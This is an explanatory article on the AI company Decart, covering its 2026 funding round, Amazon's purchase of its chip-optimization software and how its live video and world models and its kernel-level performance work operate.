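# Decart's $300 million funding round of May 2026

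## What Decart makes and what the terms of the deal mean

Decart is an Israeli-founded artificial intelligence company that makes live video models and software for running AI models faster. On 18 May 2026 it announced a $300 million funding round led by the venture capital firm Radical Ventures. The round valued Decart at nearly $4 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Decart raises $300M for its AI optimization software, world models* (2026). On 23 November, Amazon agreed to buy the company's main software and hire its team. The price was about $7.5 billion, according to one unnamed person familiar with the deal cited by Dina (2026) in *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn*.

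Amazon wants the Decart Optimization Stack (DOS), software that makes AI models train and run faster on several kinds of chip. Decart licenses DOS to cloud providers and AI laboratories, and runs its own two model families, Lucy and Oasis, on it. Lucy edits video, including live video. For example, a shopper in front of a department store screen can see themselves in a coat they have not put on. Oasis generates interactive worlds, at first for games and later for training robots and vehicles. Amazon's purchase excludes both model families, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B*.

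### Training and inference

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, with a recipe for combining them with an input. During training, a computer sets the weights by running examples through the model, measuring how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, many millions of times. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. A developer pays for training once per version but for inference every time someone uses the model, so the cost of inference grows with use.

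That bill is unusually high for live video. A chatbot computes only while it writes an answer, but Lucy has to generate a new full-HD picture 30 times a second for as long as the customer stays connected (the rate given in Decart's *Lucy 2.5* for the July 2026 version). Decart's *Unlock the full potential of AI compute*, the product page for DOS, puts the cost of real-time video at one cent per second. At that price, a two-minute virtual fitting would cost $1.20, which a clothing retailer might well accept, but three hours of television redrawn for each viewer would cost $108 per person. Whether live AI video becomes a mass product depends a good deal on how much further that cost can fall, which is one reason a company with video models would put so much work into efficiency software.

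### World models

A world model is an AI model that predicts how a scene will change, often as video, in response to what happens or what a user does in it. The idea predates the current products by decades. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, describe an early design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in which a controller chose actions and an additional module learned to predict the next inputs from earlier inputs and actions. With such a module a machine can try out an action in simulation before taking it. Their general formula is:

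p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here *s* is the state of the world, *o* is what the machine observes, *a* is its action, and *r* is a reward, a score for how well things are going. Given the current state and an action, the model assigns probabilities to the next state, the next observation and the reward.

Video models that people can steer need a slightly different version. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling*, write it as:

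oₜ₊₁ ~ p(oₜ₊₁ | Hₜ, aₜ, cₜ)

The model draws the next frame, oₜ₊₁, from a range of likely ones. Which frames are likely depends on the history so far (Hₜ), the user's latest action (aₜ), such as a key press, and any further condition (cₜ), such as a text prompt or a reference image. The model then adds the new frame to the history and repeats the calculation.

An ordinary video generator, by contrast, takes one instruction and computes all the frames of a clip together, so the end of the clip can influence the beginning. A live model cannot do this, because the later frames depend on things the user has not yet done. It has to generate the video frame by frame, and a small flaw in an early frame can spread into all the later ones. According to SiliconANGLE, Decart addressed this problem in Lucy by showing the model its own imperfect output during training, so that it would learn to detect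 and correct such flaws.

Oasis fits the formula closely. *Introducing Oasis 3* describes a version in which a text prompt sets the scene, and each new frame depends on the previous frames and the robot's latest action. Decart's model outputs three synchronised camera views because a robot or a self-driving car uses more than one camera.

Lucy is less obviously a world model. Most of what happens next comes from the camera, and the model changes how it looks. A shopper's instruction to change the coat acts more like the condition *c* than like an action inside the scene. Decart calls Lucy a world model in its announcement of the round, but on its home page, *The Live AI Lab the World Runs On*, it lists Lucy under "World Editing" and Oasis under "World Generation". Researchers have no agreed test for what counts as a world model. Zidan and colleagues note that some specialists reserve the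 term for a model that predicts the next state and the reward, while others extend it to general-purpose simulators, and that OpenAI's video generator Sora set off an argument about whether it qualified. The labels "editing" and "generation" are more informative about what Decart sells than "world model" is.

### Three kinds of chip

These models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. The work divides into many small pieces, which a chip with many cores can process in parallel. DOS supports three families of such chips.

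Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, began as hardware for computer game graphics. Most AI developers now use them, partly because of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Industry observers told CTech, an Israeli business news site, that Amazon's hardware performs strongly but Amazon still trails Nvidia in software because of CUDA.

Google designed its tensor processing unit, or TPU, for the arithmetic of neural networks. Amazon's equivalent, Trainium, comes from Annapurna Labs, a chip designer that Amazon bought in 2015 for an estimated $350 million to $400 million, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers*. Despite its name, Trainium handles inference as well as training. According to Deutscher, the newest commercially available version, Trainium3, reaches 2.52 petaflops on eight-bit numbers, or about 2.5 million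 billion operations a second. At that speed, a chip producing 100 video frames a second could perform about 25 trillion operations per frame. Real programs get fewer because cores often sit idle while they wait for data.

Moving a model from one of these chips to another takes work because the chips arrange cores and memory differently, and each needs its own low-level instructions. SiliconANGLE reports that fitting a model to a new chip can take months, and that Decart says DOS reduces this to a few weeks. Companies that run AI models could then use whichever computing is cheapest or most available. Chip makers could also win over customers who had written their models for Nvidia's hardware. Amazon has a large chip business to protect, with an annual revenue rate that it puts above $25 billion.

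### Latency and throughput

Decart advertises two kinds of speed that are easy to confuse. Latency is the delay between an input and the system's response. Throughput is how much output the system produces per second, measured in frames for video and in tokens (words or pieces of words) for language models.

In its announcement of the round, Decart said that video running on DOS reaches up to 100 frames per second, or one every 10 milliseconds, and that Lucy responds to a user in under 30 milliseconds. A system can take 30 milliseconds to respond and still deliver a frame every 10 if it works on several frames at once. Suppose each frame goes through three 10-millisecond steps: reading the camera image, redrawing it, and sending the result to the screen. The system can send one frame while it redraws the next and reads a third, so it finishes a frame every 10 milliseconds even though each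 takes 30. The number of frames in progress is throughput multiplied by latency, here 100 × 0.03 = 3.

Throughput and latency also need different fixes. Adding a second identical machine doubles the number of video streams a company can serve, but it doesn't give any single user a quicker response. Distance adds latency without reducing throughput, so a stream from another continent can arrive late even at the full frame rate. This is why Decart has been working with the American cable company Comcast to run models on Nvidia GPUs closer to customers, with a target latency of under 35 milliseconds.

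Oasis 3 has lower throughput and higher latency than Lucy. It runs at 22 frames per second, or one frame every 45 milliseconds, with a latency of under 200 milliseconds. At a latency of 200 milliseconds, about four frames would pass before a robot's action appeared in the picture, and a simulated car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel nearly three metres.

Decart's figures do not always agree. The DOS product page gives Lucy's response time as under 40 milliseconds, while the May announcement gave under 30. Lucy 2.5 runs at 30 frames per second, well short of 100. The numbers probably belong to different versions and settings. It seems safest to read "up to 100" as the most the software has reached under favourable conditions, not as what a typical customer sees.

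Dean Leitersdorf, Decart's chief executive, told CTech that the company's video had peaked at 26 frames per second on a GPU and was approaching 101 on Trainium. That shortens the gap between frames from 38 milliseconds to about 10. He said the human eye would barely notice the difference, but that in a robot or an autonomous vehicle it could decide whether an accident happens. That is possible, but for a vehicle the delay before each response matters at least as much, and frame rate doesn't measure that delay.

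A chip running a language model usually answers many users at once, so its operator has to trade speed per user against total output. For example, a chip might give 100 users 50 tokens a second each, for a total of 5,000. If the operator admits only 10 users, each might get 200 tokens a second, but the total drops to 2,000. Decart claims that DOS increases a chip's total output at any given speed per user.

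The size of the improvement depends on what Decart compares itself with. In May the company advertised more than 1,600 tokens per second for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps), against an industry average of around 200, a roughly eightfold difference. Its product page claims responses up to three times faster per user than "leading systems". The second comparison is more relevant to a buyer choosing between good suppliers.

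### How a venture round works

A private company's shares have no stock-market price. To raise money, the company creates new shares and sells them to a group of investors at a negotiated price, and each such sale is called a round. The letters attached to rounds (Series A, Series B and so on) indicate little more than their order. Radical Ventures has used two different letters for the same Decart investment. Its portfolio page, *Decart*, describes it as Series B, while Jacobs's *The World Model Infrastructure Layer* describes it as Series C.

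Larkfield, an invented company, has 8 million shares, all owned by its founders and staff. Investors agree that the business is worth $40 million as it stands. This is the pre-money valuation, and it sets the price at $5 a share. The investors put in $10 million and receive 2 million new shares. Larkfield now has 10 million shares and $10 million more in the bank, so its post-money valuation is $50 million. The investors own 20% of the company. The founders and staff still have all their shares, but those shares now make up 80% of the company.

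News reports often give a valuation without specifying whether it is pre-money or post-money. If $50 million had been Larkfield's pre-money valuation, the same $10 million would have bought only a sixth of the company. Decart did not disclose its valuation in May, as The Next Web's *Decart raises $300M* noted, though Radical Ventures now gives it as $4 billion.

The lead investor in a funding round normally negotiates the price and terms, puts in a large share of the money and often takes a board seat. The other investors then join on those terms. Jordan Jacobs, the managing partner who wrote Radical's post about Decart, joined the board alongside the founders and two earlier backers, Sequoia and Benchmark.

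Most venture investors are financial investors, who want to sell their shares at a profit. A strategic investor is a company that invests partly because the business it backs is useful to its own. If a shipping line put $1 million into Larkfield, it might care more about better forecasts for its routes than about the return on its shares. Nvidia, which makes chips that DOS runs on, was among the investors in Decart's round.

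Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, while founders and staff hold common shares. The main difference is that when somebody buys the company, preferred shares carry a liquidation preference, the right to receive a set sum before common shareholders get anything. Usually that sum equals the original investment, and the investors can instead convert to common shares if that would pay them more. Larkfield's investors would fare as follows, leaving aside debts and fees.

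| Sale price | Value of the preference | Value of a 20% share | Investors receive | Founders and staff receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $8 million | $1.6 million | $8 million | nothing |
| $30 million | $10 million | $6 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| $50 million | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| $100 million | $10 million | $20 million | $20 million | $80 million |

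The preference makes a difference only in a poor sale, when it protects the investors. It also means that a headline valuation overstates the value of the common shares. The $50 million figure prices all 10 million Larkfield shares at the $5 that investors paid for shares with this protection, although only 2 million shares have it. Some investors negotiate a harsher "participating" preference, under which they first take their money back and then also share in what remains. In the $30 million sale, that would give Larkfield's investors $14 million instead of $10 million.

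A buyer can also buy a single asset from the company and hire the people who built that asset, without buying the company itself. The company receives the money for the asset, and shareholders have a claim on it in the order their contracts set out. The staff receive any pay the buyer promises them for staying in their new jobs. Suppose a buyer spends $100 million on Larkfield this way: $60 million for the forecasting software and $40 million in pay for the team. If Larkfield then distributes the $60 million, its investors receive $12 million. They would have received $20 million if the buyer had bought the whole company for $100 million.

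## 2023 to 2025: a playable AI game and the first $153 million

### The founders

Dean Leitersdorf and Moshe Shalev met in 2021 while serving in Unit 8200, a technical unit of Israeli military intelligence. Shalev recalled in Ynet's *We could have built a great company to sell to Nvidia* that he went to Leitersdorf with a professional question and they talked in a corridor for four hours.

Leitersdorf grew up in Israel, Switzerland and California. He earned three computer science degrees at the Technion, an Israeli technical university, mostly during his military service, and finished his doctorate at 23. According to Technion's *Dean Leitersdorf*, he worked on speeding up very large calculations, such as multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and for several years running had the fastest methods for one version of that problem on networks of computers. AI models consist largely of matrix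 multiplications, so his thesis was closely related to Decart's first product.

Shalev is about 11 years older and comes from a Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) family in Bnei Brak, near Tel Aviv. He had left religious school and was studying accounting when he ran into a uniformed Haredi acquaintance who had joined Unit 8200 through a special programme. Shalev signed up too, although he "knew nothing about computers", he said in an interview quoted in *From Bnei Brak yeshiva to a $7.5 billion exit* (Brandwein, 2026). He began with a course in software testing and stayed in the army for almost 14 years. By the end he was the right-hand man of the unit's commander, according to Calcalist's *Inside Decart* (2025).

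In August 2023 Leitersdorf, who had gone to Singapore for postdoctoral research, phoned Shalev and told him they had to be part of the AI boom. They registered Decart on 7 September. A month later the army called both up as reservists and kept them for months.

Dean's younger brother Orian is the third founder, though accounts differ on when he became one. Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies, lists him among those who founded Decart in September 2023. Brandwein writes that he joined the founding team later, which fits the early documents better because Decart named only Dean Leitersdorf and Shalev when it introduced itself in October 2024. Orian was then 21 and finishing his doctorate, with which he was about to break Dean's record as the Technion's youngest PhD graduate, as Technion's *Multipurpose Memory* (2024) reported. He researched computer memory that can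 also calculate, which reduces the need to move data to a processor and back. He is now Decart's chief scientist.

### Efficiency software and the seed round

Decart's first product, an early form of DOS, made Nvidia GPUs do more useful work. By December 2023 it had attracted a customer worth several million dollars. Decart (2024) said in its first press release that it had become profitable within a few months of launching.

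Shalev told Calcalist that everyone advised the founders to keep working on efficiency software. But the founders tested their plans by imagining what a future Wikipedia article would say about the company, and efficiency software did not pass. They wanted a consumer product with a billion users. Leitersdorf told Ynet that they could have built a great company to sell to Nvidia or another giant, but had chosen not to. About two years later, they agreed to sell the efficiency software to Amazon.

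The investor Oren Zeev put in the first money in September 2023. The founders spoke to ten funds about the seed round, a start-up's first substantial funding round, and half wanted to invest. Most of the others believed in the technology but couldn't tell what the final product would be, and one investor doubted that an Israeli company could train AI models.

Sequoia Capital led the $21 million round. Its *Partnering with Decart* compares Decart to the early Google, which built a faster product at a much lower cost by getting more out of cheap consumer hardware while its rivals bought expensive servers. On this view, which the founders shared, the efficiency software mattered mainly because it would make a consumer product affordable.

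Published dates for the seed round range from mid-2024 to October 2024. The founders told Calcalist that they raised it in August. Decart announced it on 31 October, which is probably why some reports date it to that month. Calcalist's later article *Decart hits $3.1 billion valuation on $100 million raise* counts three rounds in the 11 months to August 2025, which would put the seed in September. Most likely, Sequoia agreed terms in August, the deal closed some weeks later, and Decart delayed the announcement until it had something to show. According to Calcalist's *Decart raises $25 million, surges to $500 million valuation*, the round valued the company at $100 million post-money, so the new investors bought about 21% of it.

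### How Oasis turned key presses into video

Decart released Oasis, a playable AI game, on the day it announced the seed round. It looked like Minecraft, a game in which players dig up and stack blocks. An ordinary game stores the position of every block and draws the scene from that record. Oasis generated each picture from the last few pictures and the player's keyboard and mouse input, without storing block positions. It learned to do this from recordings of Minecraft being played. If a player facing a hill pressed the key to walk forward, the model drew a slightly larger hill, because hills in the recordings usually looked slightly larger after that key press.

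The model first compresses its pictures. The demo ran at 360p, which for a widescreen frame means 640 × 360 pixels with three colour values each, or 691,200 numbers. An autoencoder, a network with one half that shrinks a picture and another that restores it, turns these into a much smaller set, and the main model works only on that set. This saves computation and, as Decart explains in its technical post, lets the model focus on the larger features of a scene.

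The next frame starts out as random noise in this compressed form, and the model removes the noise in several steps, a method called diffusion. It learns to do so from real frames that its developers have deliberately spoiled. The usual formula for spoiling a frame is:

z̃ = √α · z + √(1 − α) · ε

Here *z* is the compressed frame, *ε* is random noise, and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the frame is kept. With α = 0.64, for example, the result is 0.8 times the frame plus 0.6 times the noise. During training, the model receives the noisy frame and estimates the noise in it. Once it can do this for any value of α, it can start with pure noise and remove a little of it at a time until a clean picture remains.

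Pure noise could turn into any picture, so the model needs guidance on which one to produce. Oasis is a transformer, the type of network that runs chatbots. It divides a frame into patches and calculates how much each patch should draw on the others, an operation called attention. Some layers apply attention within the frame, which keeps the picture coherent, for example by putting trunks under treetops. Other layers apply it to previous frames, which keeps the trees where they were. The model also uses the player's latest input, so a turn to the left moves the scene to the right.

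Finally, the autoencoder restores the frame to full size for display, while the model adds the frame to its history and starts on the next one. Each frame took 47 milliseconds on Nvidia's H100 GPUs, just under the 50 milliseconds available at 20 frames per second.

Other video models of the time, such as OpenAI's Sora, could take 10 to 20 seconds to make one second of video. Decart and Etched wrote in *Oasis* (2024) that live play requires generation more than 100 times faster. Their figures support a factor of 10 to 20, unless the comparison also accounts for the number of chips each system used. The low resolution also helped, since a 360p frame has a ninth of the pixels of a full-HD one.

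The companies also published the weights of a 500-million-parameter version that people could run on their own machines. Some news reports gave that as the size of Oasis, but the online demo ran a larger model whose size the companies did not disclose.

### Why errors build up

Flaws spread from frame to frame in a live model because it is trained to continue real recordings, but in use it continues frames it has made itself, each with small flaws. The further these frames drift from the training data, the worse the model gets at continuing them.

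A simplified equation shows how much depends on the way the model treats old flaws:

eₙ₊₁ = g · eₙ + d

The error in the next frame is the error in the current one, multiplied by a factor *g*, plus a small new error *d*. If *g* is 1.01, so that each frame increases the existing error by 1%, then after 20 seconds of Oasis (400 frames) the error is more than 5,000 times *d*. If *g* is 0.9, so that the model corrects a tenth of the existing error in each frame, the total never exceeds 10 times *d*, however long the video runs, even though every frame adds new error.

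Decart and Etched used two methods to make Oasis less sensitive to flaws in earlier frames. The first was Diffusion Forcing, a training technique that Boyuan Chen and colleagues published in 2024. Ordinary video diffusion applies the same amount of noise to every frame of a clip. Diffusion Forcing draws a separate amount for each frame, so α in the formula above might be 0.9 for one frame and 0.3 for the next. The model learns to work out the right picture from frames of mixed quality without relying too heavily on any one of them.

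The companies then used this while Oasis was running, in a method they call dynamic noising. In the early steps of generating a frame, the system adds noise to the history, which hides small flaws but leaves the broad layout of the scene visible. In the later steps it gradually removes the noise so the model can copy fine details, such as the texture of a block. The method is a compromise because the noise also hides correct details.

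### Etched and the cost of an hour's play

Etched was designing Sohu, a chip that would run only transformers and so could leave out the circuits that a GPU needs for other work. Earlier AI models of games, such as GameNGen and DIAMOND, had used other kinds of network. Decart and Etched chose a transformer for Oasis partly because it would run fast on Sohu. Etched says in *Oasis* (2024) that it ran hundreds of experiments to find the best design. Sohu was not yet a product, though, and the demo ran on Nvidia's H100s.

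Etched promised that Sohu would generate 4K video with models of more than 100 billion parameters and serve over ten times as many users as the H100. TechPowerUp (2024) put the figures at five players on eight H100s and 65 on eight Sohu chips. NYU's *This AI-generated version of Minecraft may represent the future* quotes Siddharth Garg, an associate professor at New York University, as "very skeptical" that a more specialised design alone could bring a tenfold improvement. Decart's next model also ran on Nvidia chips.

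Decart said that its software had already cut the cost of generating video from around $100 an hour to 25 cents. This is the company's most important claim from the period, but it is hard to reconcile with other figures. Five players on eight H100s use 1.6 GPUs each. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, each player costs $3.20 an hour, about 13 times Decart's figure. Decart's current product page lists a price of one cent per second, or $36 an hour. Full HD at 30 frames per second has 13.5 times as many pixels as 360p at 20, which would raise 25 cents to about $3.40. The remaining gap between $3.40 and $36 could reflect a larger model or Decart's profit margin. The 25 cents may also have applied only under ideal conditions, with several players sharing each chip.

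### A million players and their complaints

Oasis was free to play online, and Decart counted a million users in just over three days, which Leitersdorf pointed out was faster than ChatGPT. Ynet put the total at 5 million within a week. Neither figure shows how many people returned after trying it once, though Shalev said that some played for hours. Calcalist wrote admiringly that the servers had not crashed, but Shalev recalled that "nothing was working" at launch and that his team added computing capacity for thousands more players in 45 minutes.

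Many of those players noticed that the world changed when they looked away. A player could turn away from a hill, turn back, and find a lake. This fault is separate from the build-up of errors, and it would remain even if every frame were perfect. Oasis took in only a limited number of past frames. Once the hill was no longer in those frames, the model had no record of it and generated something plausible in its place.

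In a comment on ChadNauseam's Hacker News post *Oasis*, a player with the username redblacktree compared the experience to dreaming in Minecraft. The player also said that anyone who stared at something dark until the screen went black would find it difficult to get back to anything else. One would expect this of a system that predicts each frame from the ones before, because when all the previous frames are black, the most likely next frame is black too.

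Decart and Etched acknowledged most of the faults. Distant scenery was fuzzy, the contents of a player's inventory could change for no reason, and the model struggled with scenes unlike its training data. The last weakness mattered more once Decart let players start a world from an uploaded picture, a feature covered in The Decoder's *AI-generated game Oasis now turns images into playable 3D worlds* (2024). The companies suggested that larger models and more data would solve most of these problems.

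Another Hacker News commenter, robotresearcher, argued that a designer cannot create a game by setting a model's weights directly, so the method might copy an existing game but would be a poor way to make a new one. This seems a fair objection to Oasis as a product, since a game depends on rules that hold every time. In a reply on social media quoted by TechSpot, Decart agreed that Oasis was no better than the original game and called it a showcase for real-time generation. Decart and Etched did not receive permission to copy Minecraft from Microsoft, which owns the game, but Microsoft took no legal action, according to *Oasis (Minecraft clone)* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

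Investors were more impressed than the critics. In late November, Calcalist reported that Decart was raising $25 million at an estimated valuation of $500 million. On 19 December 2024, Decart announced that it had raised $32 million. Benchmark led this Series A round, and Sequoia and Zeev Ventures invested again. Decart did not disclose the valuation, according to Calcalist's *Decart raises $32M in second funding round in two months*. If the $500 million estimate is right, the valuation had risen fivefold in about three months. The company had 25 employees. Decart said that the viral launch had captivated investors and helped make the round possible.

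### MirageLSD: from game worlds to live video

Decart released its second model, MirageLSD, in mid-2025 after about half a year of work (LSD stands for "live-stream diffusion"). Users pointed a camera at themselves, or chose a film or a game, and typed a description of how the video should look. The model then redrew the video as it played, for instance as a world of wizards in which pens became beams of light.

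The method is close to that of Oasis, with the camera in place of the keyboard. In the notation of Decart's technical report, the model predicts each frame as:

Fᵢ₊₁ ~ p(Fᵢ₊₁ | Fᵢ₋₂, Fᵢ₋₁, Fᵢ, Iᵢ₊₁, P)

The *F*s are frames that the model has generated, *I* is the newest frame from the camera, and *P* is the user's written prompt. Oasis had to keep track of where the hill was. This is easier for MirageLSD because the camera supplies a new picture of the real scene with every frame. If the user looks away and back, the camera still shows the same room. The model still has to keep the style consistent, including details such as the colour of a wizard's robe.

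Errors could still build up through the generated frames, and Decart said that earlier models could not run beyond 20 or 30 seconds without severe loss of quality. It kept Diffusion Forcing and added what it calls history augmentation. During training, Decart added imitations of the model's typical mistakes to the history frames and had the model produce a clean next frame anyway. This trains the model to correct its mistakes more directly than random noise does, because noise only loosely resembles them. When the model is running, Decart also gives it a signal that the history may be inaccurate. In the earlier equation, these methods are meant to bring g below 1.

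Decart advertised MirageLSD's generation as "infinite" and published a chart comparing it with maximums of 20 seconds for Sora and 8 for Google's Veo 3. Those models make finished clips of a fixed length from scratch. The chart shows that they cannot do what MirageLSD does, but it gives little indication of which model makes better video.

MirageLSD had to produce each frame in under 40 milliseconds. GPUs are badly suited to this because they work most efficiently on large batches, and a live stream supplies one frame at a time. Decart made three main changes:

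- It combined kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one step of a model's calculation across a chip's many cores, and starting each one takes time. Decart merged many of them into "mega kernels", which also handled the communication between GPUs while the calculation continued.
- It pruned the model, removing weights that contributed little and adjusting the sizes of the remaining parts to suit Nvidia's Hopper generation of GPUs.
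- It reduced the number of noise-removal steps through distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reach in a few steps the result that a larger one reaches in many. Each step requires a full pass through the model, so the savings can be large. With a related method, Yin (2025), in *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models*, cut the number from 50 to 4.

Decart said that MirageLSD responded 16 times faster than earlier models and ran at 24 frames per second. The Decoder's *Decart launches MirageLSD, an AI model that transforms live video feeds* reported 20 frames per second at a resolution of 768 × 432. By either figure, MirageLSD was only modestly faster and sharper than Oasis. Its larger advance was handling any scene in front of a camera, while Oasis was limited to Minecraft.

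Decart acknowledged that the short history still made it hard to keep a character's identity consistent over a long stream. Users had little control over individual objects, and extreme style changes could distort their shapes.

### The $3.1 billion round

*Decart raises $100 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* (Garfinkle, 2025) reported the company's third round on 7 August 2025. Sequoia, Benchmark and Zeev Ventures invested again, and the Israeli fund Aleph joined them. Neither Garfinkle nor Calcalist named a lead investor. Garfinkle called the round a Series B, which suggests "Series C" is the right label for the May 2026 round.

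| Round | Announced | Amount | Lead investor | Reported valuation | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 31 October 2024 | $21 million | Sequoia Capital | $100 million | 21% |
| Series A | 19 December 2024 | $32 million | Benchmark | about $500 million | about 6.4% |
| Series B | 7 August 2025 | $100 million | none named | $3.1 billion | about 3.2% |

The shares in the last column assume that all three valuations are post-money, though Calcalist specified this only for the seed round. On that assumption, the earlier owners gave up about 28% of the company, mostly in the seed round, to raise $153 million.

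Leitersdorf said Decart had not needed the new money, because it had spent less than $10 million of its earlier funding. The efficiency software was bringing in tens of millions of dollars, enough to cover Decart's own GPU spending. But that revenue alone can hardly explain Decart's valuation. If it came to $50 million a year, investors were paying 62 times revenue for a company of just over 60 people.

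The valuation makes more sense as a bet on live video, which Decart was not yet selling on any significant scale. Leitersdorf told Garfinkle that he wanted to build a trillion-dollar company, and that AI chatbots and agents were already changing every major use of the consumer internet except creativity and fun. He expected significant sales of the Mirage model within months.

### The first Lucy models and what they fixed

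Decart soon replaced Mirage with Lucy. MirageLSD restyled the whole picture according to a written prompt. Lucy 2.0, which Decart built on MirageLSD and a model called Lucy Edit 1.0, could also change a single element, such as a person's clothes or a product on a table, without altering the rest. This addressed much of the earlier complaint about control over individual objects and made the model useful for retail as well as entertainment. Decart's *Introducing Lucy 2* describes how users could guide the model with a reference image as well as with words. Lucy 2.0 also produced full HD video at 30 frames per second, with more than six times as many pixels per frame as The Decoder had reported for MirageLSD.

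One early use was live streaming. In October 2025, Decart demonstrated its live video at TwitchCon, a convention for streamers. According to one account cited by Contrary Research, streamers charged viewers $3 an hour for the effects and made thousands of dollars an hour in tips. These earnings are evidence of demand, although income from a novelty may not last.

Oasis improved less on its main fault, which was forgetting where things were. Oasis 2.0, released in September 2025, ran in full HD at 30 frames per second, but it restyled existing Minecraft worlds, such as by turning a desert into the Swiss Alps. Minecraft could keep track of where things were, so the new version avoided the memory problem without solving it. Decart returned to generating whole worlds with Oasis 3 in 2026, but a New York street still drifted into a generic Western city during testing.

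*Rolling Forcing*, a paper presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, reports that most systems for streaming video still suffer from severe error accumulation. It proposes removing noise from several frames at once, leaving more noise in the later ones, so that a flaw in one frame is less likely to become final before the next takes shape. This is probably a drawback for a live system, because the later frames begin to form before the user has acted.

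## 2025 to early 2026: software that gets more work out of AI chips

Few programs use more than half of a chip's advertised speed. Amazon says the AI industry considers 40 to 50% well optimised. Decart developed DOS to use more of that speed, and said in December 2025 that its upcoming video model, Lucy 2, had reached 80% of the advertised speed of Amazon's Trainium3.

### Why chips stand idle

A chip keeps a model's weights, and usually its intermediate results, in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor. Before the cores can calculate with a number, they have to fetch it into SRAM, a much smaller and faster store on the chip itself. Trainium3 has 144 gigabytes of HBM and can move 4.9 terabytes a second, according to GeekRadar's *Why Amazon wants Decart's software for Trainium, in milliseconds* (2026). Its peak speed is 2.52 petaflops, so to run at that speed the cores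 need to perform about 514 operations for every byte they fetch.

A language model answering a single user falls far short of that. For each token, it uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. If each weight takes up one byte, that is two operations per byte, and the chip runs at about 0.4% of its peak. Serving hundreds of users together helps a great deal because the chip can fetch each weight once for all of them. This is less of a problem for video models, since a frame can contain thousands of patches and the model applies the same weights to every one. They use the chip inefficiently in the smaller steps between the big matrix multiplications, which perform only an operation or two on each number.

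Starting kernels also takes time. One pass through a model can involve hundreds of kernels, and parts of the chip sit idle while one kernel finishes and the next gets ready. Hazy Research, a group at Stanford University, measured the effect on an Nvidia H100 running a small language model for one user at a time. The group's *We Bought the Whole GPU* (2025) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for running language models, used only about half of the chip's memory bandwidth.

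These gaps matter more in live video than in most AI work. Decart notes in its account of Lucy 2 that delays too small to matter in other work become important when every frame has a deadline. If a model makes four passes per frame, and each pass runs 300 kernels with a 5-microsecond gap after each, the gaps add up to 6 milliseconds per frame. A chip that produces 100 frames a second has only 10 milliseconds for each one.

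The third source of delay is communication between chips. When several chips share a model, each calculates part of a layer, and they have to exchange results before starting the next layer. Adding chips shortens the calculation but not the exchange. If one chip takes 8 milliseconds to calculate a frame, four chips take 2, plus perhaps 1 for the exchanges. With eight chips, the calculation takes 1 millisecond and the exchanges still take 1, so the chips spend half their time waiting.

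### Kernel fusion

Kernel fusion combines several kernels into one, so intermediate results can stay on the chip. Suppose a model has to multiply every number in an array by a scale, add an offset, and replace negative results with zero. Three separate kernels would each read the whole array from HBM and write it back. A fused kernel reads a small piece into SRAM, does all three steps on it, writes the result back to HBM, and moves on to the next piece.

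| Step | Trips with separate kernels | Trips with one fused kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by the scale | read, write | read |
| Add the offset | read, write | none |
| Replace negatives with zero | read, write | write |
| Total | 6 | 2 |

If the array holds 100 million one-byte numbers, each trip takes about 20 microseconds on Trainium3. Moving the data takes 122 microseconds with the separate kernels and 41 with the fused one, a saving of 81 microseconds. A model with 30 layers that uses the fused kernel once per layer, and makes four passes per frame, would save nearly 10 milliseconds per frame, which is almost all the time available for each frame at 100 frames a second.

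Some steps are harder to fuse. If a step needs the average of the whole array, for example, the kernel cannot finish the first piece until it has read the last. Cores working on different pieces then have to wait for one another, and the programmer has to coordinate them without bringing back the delays that fusion was meant to remove.

Hazy Research fused an entire language model into a single "megakernel". It used 78% of the H100's memory bandwidth and ran more than 1.5 times as fast as existing systems, according to *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (2025). Two months later, Decart cited that work as a model for the mega kernels in MirageLSD, so at least this part of Decart's method came from public research.

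How much a better kernel helps depends on what it replaces. Hazy Research (2025) also wrote a fused kernel for attention that was 20 to 35% faster than an already good one from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In *Performance engineering on Neuron*, Perry and Rasool (2025) replaced a deliberately simple attention program on Trainium with an optimised kernel from Amazon's library. Their small language model went from 0.35 to 2.99 prompts per second, more than eight times as fast. A real gain of that size can still be weak evidence of how the new software compares with a good competitor.

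### What Decart has disclosed about DOS

Decart has published little about how DOS works, as Deutscher pointed out when Amazon agreed to buy it, though the company has described what the software covers. In its funding announcement, Decart listed "hardware-aware model design", tools for kernels, "proprietary compilers" and inference optimisation among the parts of DOS. On its product page, the company adds that DOS tunes the runtime, the program that manages the work while a model runs.

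The compilers are the least documented part. A compiler translates a model into instructions for a particular chip, deciding which operations to fuse, what order to run them in, and which results to keep in SRAM. Chip makers supply their own compilers, and Deutscher found it unclear whether Decart offers its compilers as replacements.

A chip maker's compiler leaves some work to the customer. Joe Rowell, an engineer at Poolside, a Trainium customer that trains its own AI models, described this work at Amazon's re:Invent conference in December 2025. According to Kazuya's *Break through AI performance and cost barriers with AWS Trainium*, a machine-made transcript of the session, Rowell starts from ordinary code that gets "maybe 80% of the way there" and then gradually rewrites parts of it by hand. DOS may automate some of this work, but Decart has not published a test showing how much.

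More is known about how Decart sped up its own models. For Lucy 2, it ran tiny test programs on the chip to measure how many clock cycles each operation takes, then chose the model's dimensions based on the results. A simplified example shows why this helps. If a chip multiplies matrices in blocks 128 numbers wide, a layer 1,024 wide fills exactly eight blocks. A layer 1,040 wide is only 1.6% wider but takes 12.5% longer, because it needs a ninth block and leaves seven-eighths of it empty.

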